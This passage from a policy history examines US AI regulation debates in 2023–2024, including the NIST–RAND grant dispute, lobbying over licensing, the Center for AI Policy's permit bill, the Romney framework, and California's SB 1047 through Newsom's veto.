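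Their complaint about procedure had begun six weeks earlier. Lucas's spokeswoman, Heather Vaughan, told Politico that on 2 November, three days after Biden signed the order, NIST staff had informed the committee's staff that NIST intended to fund two outside groups, apparently without a competition or public notice. NIST did not mention the plan at a public meeting on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

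The members also doubted the quality of the research. They wrote that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and had not been improved by expert criticism, according to the Office of Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). They added that researchers disagreed about basic definitions and that good tests of AI systems might take years to develop. According to Politico, they also complained that outside groups often "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims". They asked NIST for a briefing on how it would award the money, as Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* also reports.

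The letter did not name the two groups. Two anonymous sources, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company, told Politico that one of them was RAND. Vaughan would not confirm or deny this, and RAND did not answer questions. But a footnote in the letter cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as a worrying example of research that had not been through academic peer review.

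A spokesperson for NIST replied that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made". NIST also promised to act openly and maintain its scientific independence. The reply partly addressed the complaint about competition, but the spokesperson would not say whether NIST staff had told the committee on 2 November that they planned to work with RAND.

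### An attack or a scientific objection?

Most of the letter was a fair objection. Congress has good reason to insist that an agency let researchers compete for public money, whichever applicants it favours. The passages that Politico and Foushee's office quoted do not mention effective altruism, Open Philanthropy or anyone's motives. The members wrote about a day before Bordelon's report on RAND's drafts appeared, so they were not reacting to it, but they could have read his report on Open Philanthropy's network, published two months earlier.

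They also had some grounds for their scientific complaint. In September Alstott had told senators that existing AI models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks that would cause pandemics". He cited no study for this. Four weeks later, RAND's newsletter *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023) described the organisation's own study of the question as preliminary. Members of Congress who had heard such a serious claim could reasonably ask for stronger evidence before NIST paid for more research.

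The complaint about secrecy was weaker. If a researcher finds that a chatbot can help someone spread a disease, publishing the full conversation might help an attacker. Such work cannot always be opened to the criticism the members wanted, though NIST could have asked cleared specialists to review it in private. The lack of peer review was also not unique to AI safety, since researchers throughout the AI field publish papers online before review and companies announce results in blog posts.

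RAND's reputation may have mattered more in private. Politico's two unnamed sources said the committee's members and staff worried about RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy and its growing interest in existential risk. The policy specialist asked how RAND was "still able to make inroads" while taking money from Open Philanthropy. The sources' account of the committee's concerns is second-hand, and one of the two worked for a company that NIST's tests might affect. Rumman Chowdhury, who had warned the same committee in June against onerous licensing, welcomed the letter and complained of "AI governance hype".

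The lawmakers who wrote the letter do not seem to have opposed government testing of AI. The committee, still under Lucas, later approved a bill for a federal centre to study how to evaluate AI systems and make them safe, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. After the Trump administration renamed NIST's institute and changed its mission, Obernolte announced a bill to make the institute permanent, MeriTalk reported.

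The letter is also poor evidence that the backlash lost licensing any votes, because it concerned research grants and Lofgren had preferred registration to licensing since June. The letter more likely damaged RAND's authority. Matheny and Alstott had asked Congress to trust RAND's judgement about a danger that few members could assess for themselves, and the leaders of the House science committee were now using RAND's work as an example of inadequate evidence.

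### The documents disclosed in 2026

Matheny's time in government came under scrutiny again more than two years later, when the Washington Examiner published *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), based on documents it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. The documents show that he recruited Ben Buchanan from Georgetown's CSET to help develop the administration's AI policy. Matheny had founded CSET, which Open Philanthropy almost entirely funded. He recruited Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which Horizon's fellowships also relied on.

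Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers rather than CSET's donors paid for his White House work. In this respect, the arrangement was less troubling than a fellowship in which an outside funder pays for a person's government work.

The Examiner's charge of a conflict of interest depended on Buchanan's later work helping to design limits on the export of advanced chips to China. Anthropic, in which Dustin Moskovitz had invested in 2021, later urged the Trump administration to keep such limits. But when Buchanan joined the White House, Anthropic was a new company with no product on the market, and he could have supported the limits for the national security reasons that the Biden administration gave. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

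Buchanan told the Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. By then Moskovitz had transferred his Anthropic shares, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

The papers add detail about how people moved between CSET and the White House, but the Examiner connected them with chip exports, not with licensing or RAND's drafts. Matheny had left the White House sixteen months before Biden signed the executive order.

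## The "doomer" label and industry lobbying in Washington in 2024

Until late 2023, the groups that wanted Washington to guard against an AI catastrophe did little lobbying of their own and worked mainly through think tanks such as RAND and fellows in congressional offices. Then the Center for AI Safety and the new Center for AI Policy registered their first lobbyists. Each group spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2023, as Bordelon reported early in 2024 in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*.

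Lobbying is easier to trace than a fellowship because lobbyists have to disclose their clients and fees, but it also gave critics a clearer target. Between them, the two groups took money from Open Philanthropy and from Lightspeed Grants, a fund that Jaan Tallinn supported. Bordelon wrote that critics saw the lobbying as a smokescreen to head off both regulation and competition. It is hard to believe that the Center for AI Policy was trying to head off regulation, since it wanted the government to require permits for risky systems, hold developers liable for severe harm and pause projects in an emergency. The critics had a better case that permits would burden smaller firms, or that Congress might neglect job losses and discrimination while it worried about extinction.

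### A bill with four permits

The Center for AI Policy went further than earlier supporters of licensing by writing a complete draft law. Its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) was model legislation that any member of Congress could adopt and introduce. The draft went online on 11 March, and the group announced it to the press on 9 April. In the group's *Release* (2024), its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that private companies lacked the right incentives to deal with the risk themselves.

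The bill would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, whose head the president would appoint with the Senate's consent. The agency would sort AI systems into four tiers, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, a long commentary by a supporter of strong rules for frontier models:

- A low-concern system, at first any system trained with fewer than 10^24 operations, would face no restrictions.
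- The developer of a medium-concern system would register its training plan and test the system every month. If the system scored 80 per cent on any of several benchmarks for dangerous abilities, the developer would have to stop training and report it.
- A high-concern system, one near the frontier or with an ability that could pose a major security risk, would need permits.
- The agency would have a year to define extremely high-concern systems. Mowshowitz thought that no existing method could make such a system safe enough to meet the bill's criteria, so this tier amounted to a ban for the time being.

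The second tier's threshold was one-hundredth of the one in Biden's executive order, but crossing it triggered only registration and testing.

A company with a high-concern system would need separate permits for its hardware, training the model, possessing its weights and offering it to users. It would have to apply again if it changed any of these substantially. A panel of three officials would score each application within 60 days. The company could appeal a refusal, first to a board within the agency and then to the courts. If it trained the model despite a refusal, the people responsible could go to prison for 10 to 25 years. Existing systems would be exempt.

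In an emergency, the president could suspend permits, seize model weights or stop frontier AI development for up to a year, and Congress would have to approve any extension. This scheme was far more demanding than the one Altman had described to the Senate.

Green-Lowe told Politico that his group had held about 80 meetings on Capitol Hill and four briefings for congressional staff. When he announced the bill, no member of Congress had agreed to sponsor it.

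### Objections to the bill and attacks on its authors

Mowshowitz reports that Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint is government censorship before publication. Americans for Prosperity had raised a similar worry about speech in 2023. Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, objected to a clause that asked courts to rewrite any unconstitutional part of the law if removing it would make the law ineffective. He took this to mean that AI was too frightening for the constitution to apply. Mowshowitz thought the clause was sensible because it asked judges to go only as far as the constitution allowed.

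Mowshowitz's own objection was more damaging. Officials would score applicants partly on their reputation and resources, so a company could follow every written rule and still fail. He feared that this would shut out newcomers, or let an administration refuse a permit to someone it disliked, such as Elon Musk. The bill barred the agency's senior staff from owning AI shares or having recently worked at a leading AI company, which would have made corruption less likely, but an honest official might still trust a large company over an unknown one.

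That summer, the libertarian magazine *Reason* published Neil Chilson's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, which combined similar objections to the bill's text with attacks on the people behind it. Chilson complained that the agency would fund itself through fines and fees, giving it a reason to impose them, and that anyone who sold or moved a single registered chip without the right form would commit a crime. He also pointed out that the administrator could tighten the rules much more easily than loosen them.

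But Chilson also called the authors part of a "radical E.A. faction", reminded readers of Sam Bankman-Fried, and included the Unabomber among his examples of extremism in other movements. He grouped the Center for AI Policy with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. He used "doomers" and "doomsayers" for all of these groups and for the officials he expected to enforce California's SB 1047 bill. The label made it easy to treat a permit system as a worldwide shutdown in disguise.

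In a letter to the magazine, Green-Lowe (2024), in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, disputed three of Chilson's claims about the text:

| Chilson's claim | Green-Lowe's reply | Which is closer? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency would govern even weather forecasting | The bill explicitly exempts such systems | Neither. On Mowshowitz's reading, weather forecasters could apply on a form of less than two pages |
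| Open-source projects would have to identify and track their users | They would pay no application fees, and regulators would have to treat them fairly | Chilson, at least for high-concern models. A waived fee does not remove the other requirements |
| The administrator could shut down the frontier AI industry alone for six months | The powers would lapse after two months without the president's approval | Green-Lowe on the length, if his account of the text is right, though two months is still a long time |

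The answer on open source was the weakest. A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot monitor its use, prevent changes to it or shut it down, and the agency would consider all three abilities before allowing a release. Mowshowitz concluded that if officials took the criteria seriously, they could never approve a high-concern model with open weights. He was content with that, but companies that depended on open models had good reason to fight the bill whatever they thought of effective altruism.

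The Center for AI Policy narrowed its proposal in 2025, exempting developers who spent less than $1 billion on training and requiring independent auditors to check a system before the government issued a permit (Center for AI Policy, 2025). By then, critics had spent a year citing the first version as proof of what the "doomers" really wanted.

### The campaign led by IBM and Meta

In May 2024 Politico described a loosely coordinated campaign, led by IBM and Meta, against strict rules for frontier AI. Other participants included Nvidia, smaller AI companies, Andreessen Horowitz and Charles Koch, the libertarian billionaire behind Americans for Prosperity. According to a passage quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #35*, they had put "tens of millions of dollars" into blocking such rules and persuading lawmakers to worry about China instead.

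IBM made its case mainly by defending open models. Christopher Padilla, its head of government affairs, told reporters that a worldwide community of developers would find more faults in a model than one company examining its own product, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say*. He and Daniela Combe, an IBM vice president, compared IBM's open approach to Linux, the freely available operating system that runs on its mainframes. Padilla wanted the law to hold developers and users liable for any harm they caused, rather than require a licence.

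IBM had hardened its position since May 2023, when Christina Montgomery told Lindsey Graham that some AI tools might need a licence. According to Padilla, she said at one of Schumer's later forums that the country did not need a licensing regime and that AI was not an existential risk.

Liability in court would avoid the delay of licensing and spare small firms the cost of applying. But it works best when a victim can identify the company responsible and the company can afford to pay. A pandemic started with a chatbot's help might meet neither condition. The comparison with Linux also has a weakness. Linux's developers can publish a fix for a fault and most users will install it, but someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has no reason to install a safer version.

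The other participants had commercial interests too. Meta gave its Llama models away, so a licence that restricted open weights would have directly undermined its strategy. Nvidia sold most of the chips that trained large models, and its lobbyists were disparaging a Center for a New American Security proposal to build controls into the chips. That dispute was over policy, but the center was one of the think tanks that Open Philanthropy funded.

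The campaign argued that strict safety rules would hold back American companies and give away their lead over China. A long wait for a licence could do this if Chinese developers faced no comparable delay. But this argument is in tension with the defence of open models, because a Chinese company can download open weights as easily as an American start-up can. Ted Lieu had raised this problem at the House Science Committee's hearing in June 2023. A defender of open models could reply that the rest of the world would then build on American models, though Chinese firms would still have them.

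### How much money, and did it work?

Nobody can check the figure of tens of millions from public filings, because companies do not have to disclose how much of their lobbying concerns AI. Henshall (2024), in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, makes the same point about the large technology companies. Roll Call reported that IBM and its subsidiaries spent $5.6 million on federal lobbying on all issues in 2023, and that IBM planned to send as many as 100 executives to Washington in one week. At their late 2023 pace, the two safety groups together would have spent about $800,000 in a year, about a seventh of IBM's total.

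Safety advocates had money. Open Philanthropy had already spent more than $330 million to prevent harm from future AI models, according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. Most of its known spending in Washington went to think tanks and fellowships, which may persuade an official over several years but are less useful when a bill needs votes. Padilla told Politico that IBM's lobbyists had outmanoeuvred the safety lobby, which had fewer connections in the capital and knew less about how Washington worked.

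Padilla had an obvious reason to praise IBM's lobbyists, but other evidence is consistent with his account. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reported that AI lobbyists mostly wanted to convince Washington that fears were overblown and that it should not copy the European Union's AI law. They did this largely by explaining the technology to members of Congress and staff who wanted help. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who took a close interest in AI, said the constant theme was "don't do what the EU has done", and that he had not heard anyone defend the EU.

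The Center for AI Safety's lobbyist, Varun Krovi, also offered technical briefings before asking for anything, so the two sides differed more in numbers than in method. Max Tegmark of MIT, who had long warned about advanced AI, compared speaking up against industry lobbying to explaining something in the front row of a heavy metal concert. Lawmakers and lobbyists told the news agency that the lack of AI legislation proved the campaign had worked, but this is weak evidence because Congress had failed to pass technology laws for years without such a campaign.

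Even the companies that had asked for regulation may have been less keen on it in private. Henshall found that companies that sounded cooperative in public tended to press for permissive or voluntary rules in closed meetings. The Center for AI Safety named OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. If Altman's lobbyists were now asking for voluntary rules, licensing had lost an important ally. OpenAI's spending on lobbying also rose from $380,000 in 2023 to $1.13 million in 2024, according to the Center for AI Policy, which was itself lobbying for stricter rules.

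### Lieu, Obernolte and Young

Politico credited the campaign with making some important lawmakers less alarmed. Its clearest example was Lieu, the California Democrat who helped lead the House AI task force. In 2023 he had said he was "freaked out" by advanced systems, called for regulation and signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk. In 2024 he told Politico that being scared of frontier models was not enough for him to legislate, and that he needed to know "what is the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop".

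In June Lieu told Roll Call that existential risks still concerned him and that he was looking at how to stop AI from giving instructions for a chemical or biological weapon, but was "still gathering data". He and Sara Jacobs, another California Democrat, had also put a clause into a defence bill to keep a human involved in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But he now wanted stronger evidence before he would vote for a broader rule. His demand resembled the House Science Committee's complaint, six months earlier, that AI safety research lacked rigour.

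Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the task force, was much more opposed to licensing. In April he called frontier licences "the wrong path" and said that scepticism about them was spreading. His explanation was that colleagues had become more realistic. They expected AI to have serious harmful effects, he said, but not "an army of evil robots rising up to take over the world". Politico noted that he had spent months talking to IBM and its allies. There is no sign that he had ever favoured licences, so his account of his colleagues is more useful evidence of a change than his own opinion. (By July 2026 he was sponsoring a bill for federal oversight of frontier AI, according to its text in the U.S. Congress.)

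Todd Young, an Indiana Republican in Schumer's working group on AI, told Politico that people grew more comfortable as they learned about the models, and came to think that "the steps our government has already taken" were mostly appropriate. By then those steps included Biden's reporting rules and the AI Safety Institute at NIST. Young was also working on a bill to set up an AI institute with Maria Cantwell, the Democratic chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. He wanted to keep the weaker measures and saw no urgent need to go beyond them.

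In these remarks, Lieu asked for a specific threat, Obernolte dismissed takeover scenarios and Young was satisfied with what the government had done. None of them mentioned effective altruism, OpenAI's board or Open Philanthropy's money. They may not have given their real reasons, but Young was unlikely to complain about Open Philanthropy, since his office had accepted a Horizon fellow.

Obernolte's remark about robots comes closest to the backlash. It mocked a position that most licensing proposals did not depend on, since Alstott and others had talked mainly about people misusing AI to make weapons. Calling a colleague a doomer does much the same thing, and such ridicule can make a proposal embarrassing without mentioning who funded it. Lieu's and Young's words contain no evidence that ridicule affected them.

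### A licence for four dangers

On 16 April, a week after the Center for AI Policy announced its bill, four senators proposed their own licence in a letter to Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young, the working group preparing the Senate's plan for AI legislation. The four were Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and Angus King of Maine, an independent who sat with the Democrats.

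Their framework, which a U.S. Senate (2024) website hosts, covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. It would apply to future models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if they were general-purpose or built for work in one of those fields. Three sets of rules followed the life of a model:

1. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power would check their customers and report big purchases.
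2. A developer would notify the government before it began training, build in safeguards against the four dangers and protect the model from theft.
3. Before release, the government would evaluate the safeguards and decide whether to grant a licence.

The licences would come in tiers. A developer could publish the weights of a low-risk model, but might be allowed to release a riskier one only to vetted customers or a limited part of the public. This was a more sensible way to treat open models than a single rule, although officials could still forbid the release of a powerful one. The senators had not decided who would issue licences, but suggested the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency or an interagency committee.

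The senators took the objections of 2023 seriously. They wanted American companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals and insisted that new rules must not "bar new entrants". They also cited Alstott's testimony and a RAND study of AI and biological attacks, evidently undeterred by Politico's report four months earlier on RAND's funding and its part in the executive order. The science was a greater weakness than RAND's reputation, because the senators cited a preliminary report from October 2023 even though RAND had published fuller results in January 2024. Those results showed no significant difference between attack plans that teams made with a chatbot's help and those they made with the internet alone.

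The Romney, Reed, Moran, King framework shows that licensing had little to do with the "doomer" caricature, since the evaluation would not have considered whether people might lose control of a model. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) welcomed the proposal but asked the senators to add that danger. Chilson's article in Reason did not mention the framework, although four senators backed it and none backed the bill he attacked.

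### What the Senate road map left out

Schumer's working group published its plan, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, on 15 May. It called for at least $32 billion a year in non-military spending on AI and asked committees to work out when the government should require models to be tested before release. It did not recommend licences or a new agency. Roll Call found that the plan and its supporting material mentioned existential risk only once, in a note that some participants at one forum were "quite concerned" about severe harm while others were more optimistic.

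The four senators had received the Romney group's framework a month earlier and did not adopt its proposed licence. Heinrich, Rounds and Young had all hosted Horizon fellows in 2023, so any control over AI policy that those fellowships gave Open Philanthropy should have shown in this document.

The working group left the legislation to the committees. The Future of Life Institute, a safety group that still wanted licences for the most advanced systems, warned in *Turning Vision into Action* (2024) that this could delay a law until it was too late. Romney told Roll Call in June that his proposal was unlikely to pass that year "because we move as slow as molasses", particularly before an election.

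### The bills of late 2024

A weaker bill got further, although it never became law. On 11 September the House Science Committee approved a federal centre to study the safety and reliability of AI systems, with no power to license them. The committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Center for AI Policy among the bill's supporters. The committee's Republicans published these endorsements on their own website five months after the Center had published its model bill, which they probably would not have done if its name had become an embarrassment to them. This suggests that the permit requirement was a bigger obstacle than the people asking for it.

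Romney's group turned its framework into a bill in December, with Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, as a fifth sponsor. The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Hassan's office. The sponsors chose a name that addressed the argument about China in advance, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act.

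The senators introduced the bill with only days of the session left. The Center for AI Policy concluded that every attempt at AI legislation in that Congress had failed, leaving little more than advice to rely on existing laws and keep watching. The bill expired when the new Congress met in January 2025, and Romney, who had not run for re-election, left the Senate the same day.

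## California's SB 1047 and the attack on its sponsors

While the federal bills of 2024 were failing, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier models that required no licence. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill in February 2024. If critics of AI safety advocates had objected only to licensing, SB 1047 should have given them much less to attack.

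In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that propose it or help write it. SB 1047's sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth group; Economic Security California Action, which works on economic policy; and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. Critics of the sponsors focused on the Center, which had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy.

### What the bill asked of developers

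The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's executive order, and cost more than $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further, took on the same duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

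The bill required a developer to protect a model from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol before training it. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026.

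The bill also banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. But the developer judged the risk, and had until 30 days after release to send the state attorney general a statement of compliance. Developers did not have to apply for permission to release a model. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, states that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime".

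That was true of the final bill, but the June version was closer to licensing. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. The auditor would have been a private firm, but it could have held up a release much as a government agency could. The amended text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) shows that Wiener replaced the certificate with a yearly audit on 3 July.

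He made larger concessions on 15 August:

| | Text of 3 July | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| State body | New Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board | No division; an existing agency sets computing thresholds and audit rules, with a nine-member board |
| Developer's duty | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care", a standard that courts already use |
| Report to the state | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, with no new criminal penalty |
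| Civil penalties for unsafe practices | Possible before any harm | Only after harm, or when public safety is at imminent risk |
| Fine-tuning | Covered above 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost | Covered only if it also costs more than $10 million |

The attorney general could seek up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for a later one. If the computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million, plus any damages.

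Anthropic had asked for the limit on penalties before harm, which Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) describes as a significant loss of protection. The company then gave the bill cautious support, though it still worried about the agency's power to set binding rules for auditors, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Some opponents were still dissatisfied, and the newsletter From the New World complained that Wiener had abolished the division "in name only". The complaint had some merit, since the Center's own lawyer, Calvin, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the division's three most important tasks had moved to the existing agency.

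### Objections to the text

Trade groups for the largest technology companies opposed the bill from February, and start-ups and their investors joined them in force after the state Senate passed it in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives. The Nation (2024) reported that none of the major AI companies supported the bill in mid-August. OpenAI and Microsoft would not back it even though it required no licences and both companies had backed federal licences in 2023.

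In a detailed letter to Wiener, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that the thresholds would catch start-ups, several of which had raised well over $100 million. But a start-up that raises that much does not necessarily spend it on computing power for one model. By the firm's own count, only three existing models exceeded even the lower figure of 3 × 10^25 operations, and the two it could confirm came from Google and Meta.

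The letter was more persuasive about fine-tuning. At a price of $100 million for 10^26 operations, fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $30 million, which few start-ups could afford in 2024. But as chips became cheaper, the July text would have covered more start-ups, because it set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. The August amendments dealt with this by adding a $10 million minimum.

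Andreessen Horowitz objected to the bill's liability provisions, arguing that the industry had no agreed tests of AI safety, so neither developers nor auditors could know what would satisfy a court. Changing the standard to reasonable care reduced this uncertainty because courts have applied that standard for centuries, but they had not yet applied it to a frontier model.

Open-weight models were harder to accommodate. According to Brookings, a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore decide that a company had failed to take reasonable care by publishing a dangerous model. Brookings noted that existing negligence law might lead to the same result. Even so, Meta and the companies that built on its models had a real reason to oppose the bill, and no amendment removed that reason.

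### Jail and the "kill switch"

Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that Y Combinator, a start-up investor, had organised a letter claiming that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The claim was false. The July text required a senior executive to certify the company's compliance under penalty of perjury. Perjury in California means knowingly stating something untrue, so an executive could be guilty of it for concealing a failed test but not for honestly underestimating a model. Wiener (2024) made the same point in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*.

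Andreessen Horowitz made a more careful version of the complaint, arguing that executives would have to swear to estimates of risk and might be prosecuted if they left out an unlikely disaster. The objection to sworn forecasts was reasonable, though a prosecutor would still have had to prove a deliberate lie. Wiener removed the perjury clause on 15 August anyway, and the final bill had only civil penalties.

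Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, claimed that the bill's "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI, because developers cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded. Wiener had already replied to Y Combinator that a recent amendment made it "crystal clear" that the shutdown duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. But the July text still left Li's reading possible, though Wiener evidently did not intend it. The text limited the duty to "derivatives controlled by a developer", and counted unmodified copies as derivatives, but it separately required the ability to shut down "a covered model" without any such limit. The August amendments added the limit there too.

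### The case against the sponsors

In Reason, Neil Chilson attacked the Center for AI Policy's federal permit bill and argued that SB 1047 only looked milder. He wrote that the Frontier Model Division could block a research proposal and would probably employ "E.A.-influenced AI doomers like those who wrote the bill". The Assembly committee's list of the division's duties includes no power to block research. Chilson had in effect treated the bill as a licensing scheme, then used the sponsors' reputation to make it more alarming. From the New World also called the Center "Doomer-backed" and the bill "a microcosm of Doomer influence".

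The most specific charge concerned Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director. He had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sold tools for testing AI models and launched publicly in July 2024. Pirate Wires (2024), a technology publication, argued that he might profit from a law the Center had helped write, because developers would need test data to satisfy their auditors.

Hendrycks replied that the audits would be like an accountant's check on whether a company had kept its promises, and that Gray Swan did not plan to offer them. His reply did not fully answer the charge, because a company that performs no audits can still profit from a safety law by selling tests. Hendrycks had a conflict of interest by the standard Tim Stretton had applied to the congressional fellows, whether or not the conflict influenced the bill.

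Gray Swan then announced that he would divest his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", and Fortune (2024) reported that he would stay on as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporter's account, puts the value of the shares at about $20 million. Giving up that much suggests that he was not promoting the bill to make money. Andreessen Horowitz held investments in nearly 100 AI developers while it campaigned against the bill, and it cited them in its letter as a sign of expertise.

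The Center's part in drafting the bill was more open than RAND's work on Biden's executive order, because the Assembly committee listed the Center as a sponsor. Pirate Wires claimed that the Center's lobbying arm had written the bill "in all but name". Nathan Calvin, the lobbying arm's lawyer, said that the lobbying arm gave technical advice and that Wiener's office made the final decisions.

### Votes, letters and polls

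The bill passed the state Senate by 32 votes to 1 in May. On 28 August, the Assembly approved the amended version by 48 to 16, and the Senate gave final approval the next day by 30 to 9, according to Tech Policy Press. Opposition in the Senate grew over the summer even though the bill had been weakened. The start-ups' campaign and the attacks on the Center both took place between the two Senate votes, so it is impossible to tell from the totals which mattered more. Most legislators voted for the bill despite both.

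Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that there was "a real risk" of companies incorporating elsewhere or withholding their models from California, CoinGeek reported. In 2023 she had found registration and outside audits more manageable than licences, but she opposed SB 1047 even though it required outside audits and no licence. Other California Democrats in the House joined her in a later letter. According to *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply by the bill's supporters, they objected that the bill would harm open-source developers and relied on federal testing guidance that did not yet exist. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also opposed the bill.

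Both sides produced polls, including three from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for AI regulation. In July, AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) described a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophes if they had not taken precautions, then gave arguments from each side. AIPI's *Poll* later tested the changes Anthropic wanted.

An August poll by the firm Bold Decision found the opposite. Rosenblatt (2024) did not name a client in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, but the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, responded when The American Prospect asked about the poll's wording. Respondents read that the bill would make "small startup companies" pay up to tens of millions of dollars if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California, but they read no argument in its favour.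 The poll's description of the size of the fines was roughly accurate, but the bill would have applied to a small start-up only if it spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning or $100 million on a new model.

AIPI wrote the fairest poll question in September with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who opposed the bill. The question mentioned audits, civil lawsuits and a new state board, as well as the danger of concentrating power and harming open-source AI, according to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

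| Poll, 2024 | Who was behind it | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | AIPI | 59% | 20% |
| On Anthropic's changes | AIPI | 65% | 25% |
| 9–12 August | Bold Decision, apparently for the Chamber of Commerce | 28% | 46% |
| 13–14 September | AIPI, with Ball | 62% | 25% |

Supporters therefore still outnumbered opponents when the question was one that a critic of the bill had helped to write. When the September poll named well-known people and groups on each side, the lead shrank, with 48 per cent in favour and 33 per cent opposed. The poll listed Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton among the supporters and Pelosi among the opponents, but it did not mention the Center for AI Safety or Open Philanthropy, so it did not test the effect of the accusations against the sponsors.

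### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) was that it regulated models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it did not consider whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to a large model's "most basic functions".

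Newsom did not mention the sponsors, effective altruism or doomers. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve". His call for rules based on "empirical evidence and science" resembles the House Science Committee's complaint about AI safety research. He also contrasted SB 1047 with bills on "specific, known risks", which echoes the charge that safety advocates were speculating, but he was objecting to their evidence rather than their motives.

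Newsom's stated reasons also differed from the industry's. Start-ups had complained that the bill might reach them, while his first complaint was that it left out smaller models. Wiener pointed out this contradiction in remarks quoted by TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. Newsom may also have had economic reasons, since he opened his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. The Chamber of Commerce thanked him for protecting the state's place as a centre of innovation. He also chose Li, one of the bill's best-known critics, to help develop new guidelines. All of this fits industry pressure better than distaste for the Center for AI Safety, although he was unlikely to mention either in a veto message.

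### SB 53 a year later

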